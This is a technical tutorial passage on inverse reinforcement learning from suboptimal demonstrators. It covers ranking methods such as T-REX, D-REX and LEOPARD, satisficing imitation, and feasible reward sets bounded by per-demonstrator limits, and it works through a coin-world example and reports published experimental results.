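Suppose someone with preferences (1,0.5) ranks three recordings that start at S. In the worst, the demonstrator wanders about and picks up nothing. In the next, it walks to M and takes the green coin. In the best, it walks to M and back before taking the red coin. Their discounted returns are 0, 0.45 and 0.81. With these preferences, the three pairwise probabilities are

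- 0.61 that green beats nothing,
- 0.59 that red beats green,
- 0.69 that red beats nothing.

Their product is 0.25 for the true preferences, 0.16 for preferences of (0.5,1), and 0.125 for a reward of zero, so the true preferences fit the ranking best of the three.

Larger weights in the same direction make the ranking even more probable, so it doesn't determine the scale. But every pair of weights that agrees with the ranking satisfies

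0 < 0.9 × w_green < 0.81 × w_red.

Under all such weights, the best policy takes L at S and "back" at M. A learner that starts at S therefore takes the red coin immediately and earns 1, although the best demonstration earned only 0.81. The detour doesn't lower the learner's return here, because the learner doesn't assume that the best demonstration is optimal.

A mistaken ranking can also mislead the learner. If the person puts the green coin above the red one, the second inequality reverses and rules out the true preferences. The learner may then go for the green coin and earn 0.45, less than the best demonstration.

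### When the learner can beat the best demonstration

We can state a general condition for beating the best demonstration. Suppose that, after suitable rescaling, the learned reward gives every policy a return within e of its true return. Let J* be the best possible true return. The policy that maximises the learned reward has an estimated return at least as high as the optimal policy's, so its true return is at least J* − 2e. It is therefore certain to beat the best demonstration if

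J* − J_best > 2e,

where J_best is that demonstration's true return. Poor demonstrations leave more room for improvement, but they can also make e larger, because the reward has to be accurate for behaviour that nobody has shown. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a learner cannot check it without knowing the true reward.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from different stages of an agent's training. They compared short extracts from the demonstrations, which gave them many more training examples. Each extract took the rank of its whole demonstration, so some of the labels were wrong. They also hid the on-screen score from the reward network. The table shows average scores for the best of three training runs. The human rankings came from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who watched the demonstrations in pairs.

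| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of human rankings | T-REX, human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

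With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games, and with human rankings on five. Ranking accuracy does not explain all the differences. T-REX did well on Beam Rider when 37% of the comparisons were wrong, but failed completely on Hero even with a perfect ranking. In a separate experiment on a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with recordings of novice human players on five games, ranking the recordings by true score. T-REX beat the best player on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best player scored 2,600, and 551 on Ms Pacman, where the best player scored 1,360. Both games, like Hero, involve mazes and several objectives. None of these tests combined human play with human rankings, which most practical uses would require.

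A correct ranking does not show why one demonstration is better than another. In Pong, T-REX learned to prefer long games, which did not lead to clear wins. In Q*bert, its learned reward predicted true scores poorly, but the agent still scored high, partly by luck, because it found a repeatable way to score points that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

Rankings also contain little information about faults that all the demonstrations share. If every driver brakes at every green light, the learner has no example of a better drive without the braking. If the best drivers brake hardest, it may even treat braking as good.

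### Producing the ranking automatically

One T-REX test ranked a learning agent's demonstrations by the order in which the agent produced them, on the assumption that later attempts are better. For a simulated running robot whose best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, T-REX reached 51.4 with this ranking and 46.9 with the true one. The assumption suits a demonstrator who is still improving but not one who is getting tired.

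D-REX, which Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and Scott Niekum introduced in 2020, creates a ranking from unranked demonstrations. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the method clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the less noisy behaviour higher. It then learns a reward from this ranking. D-REX requires no human judgements, but it relies on performance falling steadily as noise increases.

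This holds for A, because every random action makes it less likely to take the red coin straight away. It fails for the impatient agent with preferences (0.5,1). A clone that always copies the agent's most frequent actions takes the red coin from S and earns 0.5. If one in five of its actions is random, it sometimes reaches the green coin, and its return rises to 0.54. An entirely random agent earns 0.60. D-REX would rank these three in reverse order and learn that the red coin is better to take from S.

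Noise can be used to infer a demonstrator's goal only where the demonstrator's usual choices are better than random ones. This condition is much weaker than near-optimality, but a consistent mistake can still violate it. Pan and colleagues also point out that D-REX treats the demonstrations as homogeneous, so it ignores existing differences in skill.

### Combining preferences with good and bad demonstrations

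A person may be able to provide several kinds of feedback, such as good demonstrations, examples of what not to do, and comparisons between the learner's own attempts. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) turns all of these into rankings. Its method, LEOPARD, assumes that good demonstrations are better than anything the learner does, and that bad demonstrations are worse. It can also use a ranking within each group of demonstrations.

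For each trajectory τ, LEOPARD computes the probability of choosing it from a set that contains τ and everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / [exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))],

where the sum runs over the lower-ranked trajectories τ′. With one trajectory below, this is the same as T-REX's formula when β is 1. If a good demonstration has an estimated return of 0.81 and two of the learner's attempts have 0.45 and 0, its probability is 2.25/(2.25 + 1.57 + 1), or 0.47. Training raises this number by increasing the demonstration's return relative to the other two.

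The loss is the sum of −log P(τ) over all these choices, plus a penalty that keeps the reward smooth. If the loss is below log 2, the reward agrees with every comparison, because a wrongly ordered pair would make one of the probabilities at most a half and so add at least log 2 to the loss.

LEOPARD ranks "good" demonstrations above the learner's attempts, so the training signal is wrong once the learner outperforms a demonstration that is only moderately good. Direct preferences between the learner's attempts can counteract this, but the two kinds of feedback then conflict. Bad demonstrations caused a related problem in Cliff Walking, a small grid world. The learner's early attempts could easily be as bad as these demonstrations, so Brown, Ek and Mullins stopped ranking one above the other there.

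LEOPARD was tested in four simulated environments, with 16 runs for each setting. When given both preferences and good demonstrations, it did better in every environment than AILP (an adversarial method) and the common approach of learning from demonstrations first and then from preferences. The best combination of feedback depended on the task. Good demonstrations alone gave the best results on two tasks, preferences with good demonstrations on another, and all types together on Cliff Walking. All the feedback was synthetic. The preferences had random errors that followed the same kind of formula as LEOPARD's model, so the tests don't show how well it would work when people make systematic mistakes.

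### Acceptable instead of optimal

People often stop improving their behaviour once it is good enough. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that each demonstration is acceptable to the person who gave it. The learner tries to do at least as well as each demonstration on every feature that might matter, so that its behaviour will be acceptable too.

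This requires features for which less is always better, such as the distance by which a spacecraft misses its landing pad. For each demonstration, the learner computes its subdominance,

Σ max(0, m_k · (f_k − f̃_k) + 1),

where f_k is the learner's total for feature k, f̃_k is the demonstration's, and m_k sets the margin. The sum is zero if the learner beats the demonstration by at least 1/m_k on every feature.

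Suppose a novice lands 0.4 from the centre of the pad with a rotation speed of 0.2, and that m is 10 for both features. A learner that lands 0.3 from the centre with a rotation speed of 0.25 has a subdominance of 0 for distance and 10 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.5 for rotation. It must slow its rotation to 0.1 to bring the rotation subdominance down to 0.

Shah and colleagues prove that zero subdominance makes the learner's behaviour acceptable, provided the demonstrator's costs are non-negative weighted sums of the features or of increasing functions of them. The learner doesn't have to infer the weights or the demonstrator's standard. It trains its policy by policy gradient to reduce the subdominance. Demonstrations that it already beats by the margin no longer affect training, which therefore concentrates on the best ones. Another version compares short segments in the same way, so the learner can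 use the good parts of a demonstration that is poor overall.

This method trains the learner to beat each demonstration separately, rather than to equal the demonstrators' average feature totals as in feature matching. On tasks with human and synthetic demonstrations, Shah and colleagues report competitive returns and much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing imitation methods.

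The method depends on knowing the right features and which direction is better for each. If all demonstrators are slow and time is not a feature, nothing encourages the learner to be faster. Demonstrators with different goals can also make zero subdominance impossible. In the coin world, the learner would have to collect as much red as A and as much green as B in the same episode, but the episode ends once the first coin is collected.

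## Limiting the reward by how far each demonstrator may fall short

If the learner is given a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses, it doesn't need a model of the demonstrators' mistakes. It can keep every reward under which no demonstrator loses more than its limit, and discard the rest. This gives the feasible reward set from the first section, with a separate limit ε for each demonstrator.

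### One linear constraint per demonstrator

A demonstrator's gap depends on the best achievable return, which changes with the reward. Linear programming can search all rewards at once, which avoids the slow process of solving a new reinforcement learning problem for each candidate. Linear programming is a method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities in which the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added together.

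Let v be any function of the state such that, for every state and action,

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · E[v(s′)].

No policy can earn more from s than v(s), because no single step can beat what v allows for it. The optimal value function also satisfies these inequalities, so it is the smallest such v. A demonstrator with occupancy measure d earns r·d. Its gap is therefore at most ε exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities above and

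E[v(s₀)] − r·d ≤ ε,

where s₀ is a starting state. Everything here is linear in the unknowns r and v. Each further demonstrator adds only one inequality, because the same v serves for all of them.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a single expert, using only recorded trajectories. The occupancy measure and transition probabilities are estimated from these recordings, so requiring a gap of exactly zero could rule out the true reward. The method therefore allows a small positive gap, which also allows for an expert who is only near-optimal. If the recordings cover enough of the environment, the expert's gap under any reward in the estimated set is at most of the order of √(nk/N), for n states, k actions and N recorded trajectories.

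### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

A racing team can record its test drivers and juniors as well as its professionals. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study what demonstrations from such weaker experts add. They assume that one expert is optimal and that each of the others has a known limit ξ on how far its expected return from any state falls below the optimal expert's.

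In the coin world, let a red coin be worth 1, and let A be the optimal expert. As before, A's choices imply that a green coin is worth at most 0.9 but set no lower limit. Now suppose a second expert, B, always goes for green and loses at most 0.5 by doing so. From S, B earns 0.9 × w_green while A earns 1, so a green coin must be worth at least 0.56. In general, we can learn from an optimal expert only that the actions it avoids are no better than its own, but if a weaker expert takes those actions and we know the most it can lose, we can also limit how much worse they are.

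Poiani and colleagues prove that every feasible reward has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a),

where ζ(s,a) is what an agent loses by taking action a in state s. It is zero for the optimal expert's own actions and never negative. Each weaker expert adds the condition that, from every state, the expected discounted total of ζ along its behaviour is at most ξ.

A weaker expert therefore tells us nothing about actions it never takes, and nothing at all if it behaves exactly like the optimal expert. It also tells us little about its rare actions. If it takes an action with probability p, that action can be worse than the optimal one by up to ξ/p, so the limit for an action it takes on one visit in a hundred can be as loose as 100ξ. The extra condition doesn't involve V, which represents potential shaping, so weaker experts cannot rule shaping out.

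Extra experts also mean more policies to estimate. An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), works out how much data this takes. The learner can query a simulator at any state and action, and each query returns a next state and one sampled action from every expert. To estimate the feasible set to within a distance α with probability 1 − δ, any algorithm needs in the worst case at least about

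nk · (log(1/δ) + n) / (α²(1 − γ)²)

queries. This is the cost of learning from the optimal expert alone, so adding experts never makes the estimation problem easier in the worst case. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which a weaker expert takes any of its actions. If every ξ is below π_min, some problems also require about

q² · n · log(1/δ) / (α² π_min)

queries, where q is the largest ξ divided by π_min. Ignoring constants, this can exceed the first number only if π_min is below (1 − γ)²/k. With two actions and a discount of 0.9, that means an expert who takes some action on fewer than one visit in 200. Querying every state and action equally often is enough to match these lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, as long as no ξ exceeds π_min.

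### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues remove the optimal expert, leaving only imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how far it may fall short of optimal. Their learner keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, and they assume the limits are loose enough for the true reward to be among them.

Suppose that every episode in the coin world starts at S, and that the two coin weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Call the red weight x. Its true value is 1/3, so a green coin is worth 2/3 and the best policy goes straight for it, earning 0.6. The learner watches two demonstrators:

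- F always takes the red coin. It earns 0.333, so its gap is 0.267.
- G heads for the green coin but turns back from M half the time. The delays reduce its return to 0.504, so its gap is 0.096.

The learner knows both gaps but not x. Under a candidate x, the best achievable return is the larger of x and 0.9(1 − x), which are equal at x = 0.474. G collects a discounted total of 0.756 green coins, so the two constraints are

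max(x, 0.9(1 − x)) − x ≤ 0.267,

max(x, 0.9(1 − x)) − 0.756(1 − x) ≤ 0.096.

F's constraint requires x to be at least 0.333, and G's requires it to be between 0.333 and 0.485. Going straight for green is optimal when x is below 0.474 and loses at most about 0.022 in the rest of that range. The learner has nearly identified the best policy, although neither demonstrator follows it.

That loss of 0.022 is measured under the inferred reward. A learner that chose x = 0.48 and then found the best policy for it would take the red coin and earn 0.333 under the true weights, instead of 0.6. So it still matters which reward the learner picks from the range.

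In this example, G's constraint sets both ends of the range, and F's adds nothing. According to Kim and colleagues, a new demonstrator shrinks the set if and only if its limit is smaller than the largest gap it would have under any reward still in the set. If the learner sees F first, x can be anything from 0.333 to 1. At x = 1, G would have a gap of 1, which is above its limit of 0.096, so adding G shrinks the set. If the learner sees G first, F's largest possible gap in the remaining range is 0.267, which equals its limit, so adding F changes nothing.

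Kim and colleagues' test based on newly visited state-action pairs is sufficient but not necessary. If earlier demonstrators visited m pairs and the newcomer spends a share α of its discounted time elsewhere, the test requires the newcomer's limit to be below α/m. To prove this, they use a reward that gives 1/m to each visited pair and zero to the others. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the newcomer falls short of optimal by α/m. With 100 visited pairs and a share of 20%, the limit must be below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because rewards that add up to 1 over all pairs are small on average.

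### How good the demonstrators have to be

Kim and colleagues measure success by how much the best policy could lose under a reward in the set, and they prove two upper bounds on this loss. In the coin world, the loss is 0.022.

Theorem 3.6 applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. Let d be a weighted average of their occupancy measures, ε the same average of their limits, and d* the occupancy measure of the best policy. The loss is then at most

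‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. The mixture loses at most ε because returns are linear in d. Replacing d with d* changes the return by at most the first term, because no reward exceeds 1. In the coin world we can use coin totals instead of occupancies. G collects 0.144 less green than the best policy, so the bound is 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24, about ten times the true figure.

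Theorem 3.7 doesn't need any demonstrator, or mixture of them, to be close to the best policy. Suppose a route has two junctions, and the correct turn at each gives a reward of 0.5. The first driver is right only at the first junction and the second driver only at the second, so each loses 0.5, and we declare 0.5 as the limit for both. Now suppose a wrong reward gives 0.4 for the wrong turn at the first junction and 0.6 for the correct turn at the second. Under this reward, the first driver would lose 0.4 at the first junction and 0.6 at the second. The total of 1 exceeds the limit, so the learner rules the reward out. The first driver's mistake at the second junction already uses up the limit under the true reward, which leaves no room for a reward that also penalises the driver's correct turn at the first.

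In general, let r be a reward for which the best policy is optimal and r̃ a wrong one. Demonstrator k's gap under the wrong reward is

gap_k(r̃) = gap*(r̃) + (r̃ − r) · (d* − d_k) + gap_k(r),

where gap* is the best policy's own loss. In the example this is 1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5. Theorem 3.7 considers every reward under which the best policy loses more than δ. If each has a matching r and k for which the middle term is positive and the last term is within δ of demonstrator k's limit, the sum exceeds the limit and none of these rewards survives.

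Showing the correct turn at both junctions is not enough to meet this condition. Under a reward of 0.5 for the wrong turn at the first junction and 0.25 for either turn at the second, one driver falls short by exactly 0.5 and the other by nothing. This reward is therefore not ruled out, even though the truly best policy would fall short by 0.5 under it. A third driver, who is always right at the first junction and right half the time at the second, would rule it out, because this driver's true gap is only 0.25 but would be 0.5 under the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues show that if suitable demonstrators exist for every bad reward, a finite number of them is enough.

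The condition isn't necessary either. In the coin world, the middle term is negative for every reward that overvalues red. But the term is small because G's coin totals are very close to the best policy's, so G still rules out every red weight above 0.485.

### Outvoting a good demonstrator

Methods that fit one reward to all the recordings let many bad demonstrators outweigh a good one. Suppose both coins are within immediate reach and red is the better choice. One demonstrator takes red 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Two others always take green and have limits of 1, which give no information about how good they are. Red is chosen 33% of the time overall, so a maximum-entropy learner with β = 1 for everyone infers that green is worth 0.71 more than red. Under the declared limits, green can be worth at most about 0.01 more, because the good demonstrator's limit constrains the reward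 however many others disagree.

Kim and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 3.9. For maximum-entropy and ranking-based estimators, they construct datasets in which the bound from Theorem 3.6 is arbitrarily small, but the estimated reward still makes the best policy lose a constant amount. The maximum-entropy estimator in the proof can give demonstrators different values of β, but it sets them in advance from the declared limits, so the result doesn't directly cover IRLEED, which estimates precision from the data.

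The example for ranking methods such as T-REX has three actions and four demonstrations. One demonstration takes the best action, two almost always take the second-best, and one takes the worst. The ranking only places the first three above the last. Since two of these three comparisons involve the second-best action, the most likely reward puts all its weight on that action and none on the best one. The example shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead, but the same estimator would choose the right action if the ranking also placed the best demonstration above the two middling ones. The feasible-set method also has a large advantage in this example, because its inputs include the fact that one demonstrator has a gap of zero.

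### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that teleport an agent to another square. In one series of tests, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a different single portal. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories from each demonstrator. The table gives the loss of the best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

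| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more impressive, because the learner combined 20 narrow demonstrators into a reward that nearly fits a policy none of them had. The maximum-entropy method barely improved. Every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, so the method did not require each one's exact gap. The comparison fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator, and a different value might have suited the maximum-entropy method better.

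The measure has the weakness we saw in the coin world, since it gives the best policy's loss under the learned reward, not how well a newly trained policy would do under the true one. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. The learner's method of choosing from the set avoids such rewards, but a test of trained policies would have been more convincing.

For large problems, Kim and colleagues replace the linear program with neural networks and turn its constraints into penalties. They tried this on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with arithmetic questions that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote the placeholder "unknown" whenever the question needed another. After training, the model scored a fully correct answer and a copy with one wrong tool name. The comparison counted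 as a win if the correct answer scored higher.

The feasible-set method's average win rate was 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy, and it rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Kim and colleagues put the score of a reward that treats all answers alike at 0.5, so maximum entropy did worse than that. However, the feasible-set method also received an example of bad behaviour for each question, in which "unknown" replaced every tool name, the same mistake that all the demonstrators made. The maximum-entropy method had no such examples, so some of the difference may come from this information rather than from the limits.

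### Who sets the limits

Somebody has to supply the limits without knowing the reward. Poiani and colleagues derive limits for some common cases, with rewards between 0 and 1. If an expert is optimal for the right reward but has a discount γ′ instead of γ, it loses at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

For discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 1.8, and the largest possible loss is 10. For the impatient agent, with a discount of 0.4, the bound is 16.7, which is more than the largest possible loss and so doesn't limit it. An expert who plans with slightly wrong transition probabilities loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest total error in the probabilities for any action. With γ = 0.9 this factor is 180, so the bound is below 10 only if that error is below about 0.056.

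The third case is an expert whose action probabilities in any state differ from the optimal ones by at most ε in total. The paper gives a limit of ε/(1 − γ), but this is too small. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until it leaves a room for good, and it leaves by mistake with probability 0.01 at each step. The total difference in probabilities is 0.02, so with γ = 0.9 the formula allows a loss of 0.2. The agent actually loses about 0.9, because one mistake ends all its later rewards.

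When no such formula applies, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring the learner's performance on validation data. They acknowledge that better methods are needed. This approach also requires a way to judge performance, which is difficult if nobody can score the task.

The next table shows the effect of declaring the wrong limits for F and G in the coin world. The true gaps are 0.267 for F and 0.096 for G, and the true red weight is 0.333.

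| Limit for F | Limit for G | Red weights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | 0.096 | 0.333 to 0.485 |
| 0.267 | 0.15 | 0.333 to 0.516 |
| 0.267 | 0.08 | 0.443 to 0.476 |
| 0.267 | 0.05 | none |
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.474 to 0.485 |

A generous limit for G only widens the range, whose lower end now comes from F's constraint. Limits that are too small are more dangerous, so when in doubt it is safer to declare a larger one. With a limit of 0.08 for G, the learner gets a narrow range that looks precise but does not contain the true weight. A limit of 0.05 leaves no reward, which at least reveals the mistake. The last row treats F as optimal, which leaves only weights that make the red coin at least as good as the green one.

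Each limit is on how far a demonstrator falls short under the reward the learner wants to recover, not under the demonstrator's own goal. F may be excellent at collecting red coins and have no interest in green ones. Its recordings are still usable if somebody can say how much its behaviour loses under the common goal. The method therefore tolerates mixed goals better than ILEED, but that loss is harder to know when the demonstrator is pursuing something else.

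### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner that has to act needs a single reward. To avoid one that is the same everywhere, Kim and colleagues pick a reward that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a policy known to be much worse. If there is no obvious bad policy, they suggest using one that acts at random.

The result can depend heavily on the bad policy. In the coin world, the random policy collects a lot of red, so comparing with it favours green. The learner picks the correct red weight, 0.333, and goes for the green coin. If the bad policy instead walks back and forth and picks up nothing, the learner picks 0.485 and takes the red coin. This second policy leads to the worse result, even though it is far worse than the random one by the true weights and so seems the better choice for the comparison.

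Extra information about the demonstrators is more reliable. If we know that G is better than F, then 0.756(1 − x) must be at least x, which lowers the upper end of the range from 0.485 to 0.431. Going for green is optimal under every remaining weight. Kim and colleagues show that each such comparison adds one inequality to the linear program. They also propose penalising state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. This removes many uninformative rewards, but it would also penalise a good route that no demonstrator tried.

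Without extra information, the learner needs a general rule for choosing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three rules for a single expert. Picking any feasible reward works only with luck. Minimising the worst possible loss can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They prefer to minimise the average loss over the feasible rewards. Because returns are linear in the reward, this means finding the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. In the coin world, the centroid is the midpoint of the range, 0.409, so the learner goes for the green coin and earns 0.6, more than either demonstrator.

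An average depends on how we weight the rewards, and weighting them equally can favor some policies over others. If every red weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then before the learner has seen anyone act, taking red is optimal for 53% of the weights and going for green is optimal for 47%. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual choice, a uniform distribution over all rewards between −1 and 1, can have this bias. They replace it with a uniform distribution over rewards whose values and advantages stay within certain limits, which gives every policy the same weight.

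With this change, the centroid has a simple formula. For an exactly optimal expert, it is 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there. For a maximum-entropy expert who reaches every state, it is log π(a|s), up to scale. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' formula, because its arbitrary function v cancels with −v in the average, leaving only the logarithm. For demonstrator C, who takes L on 73% of its visits to S, the rewards would be −0.31 for L and −1.31 for R.

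Finding these centroids takes little data. If an optimal expert can reach 20 states, and each episode visits any given one with probability at least 0.1, then 60 sufficiently long episodes are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward if the assumed model of the expert is right. The formula treats the end of an episode as a state in which the expert keeps earning 1 at every step, because otherwise walking between S and M forever would again beat taking the coin.

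In a new environment, the centroid mostly makes the learner repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10 × 10 grid and reversed the arrow actions after the demonstrations. Their learner still tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. This is right if the expert cared about the actions themselves rather than where they led, but one expert's behaviour in one environment cannot show which it cared about.
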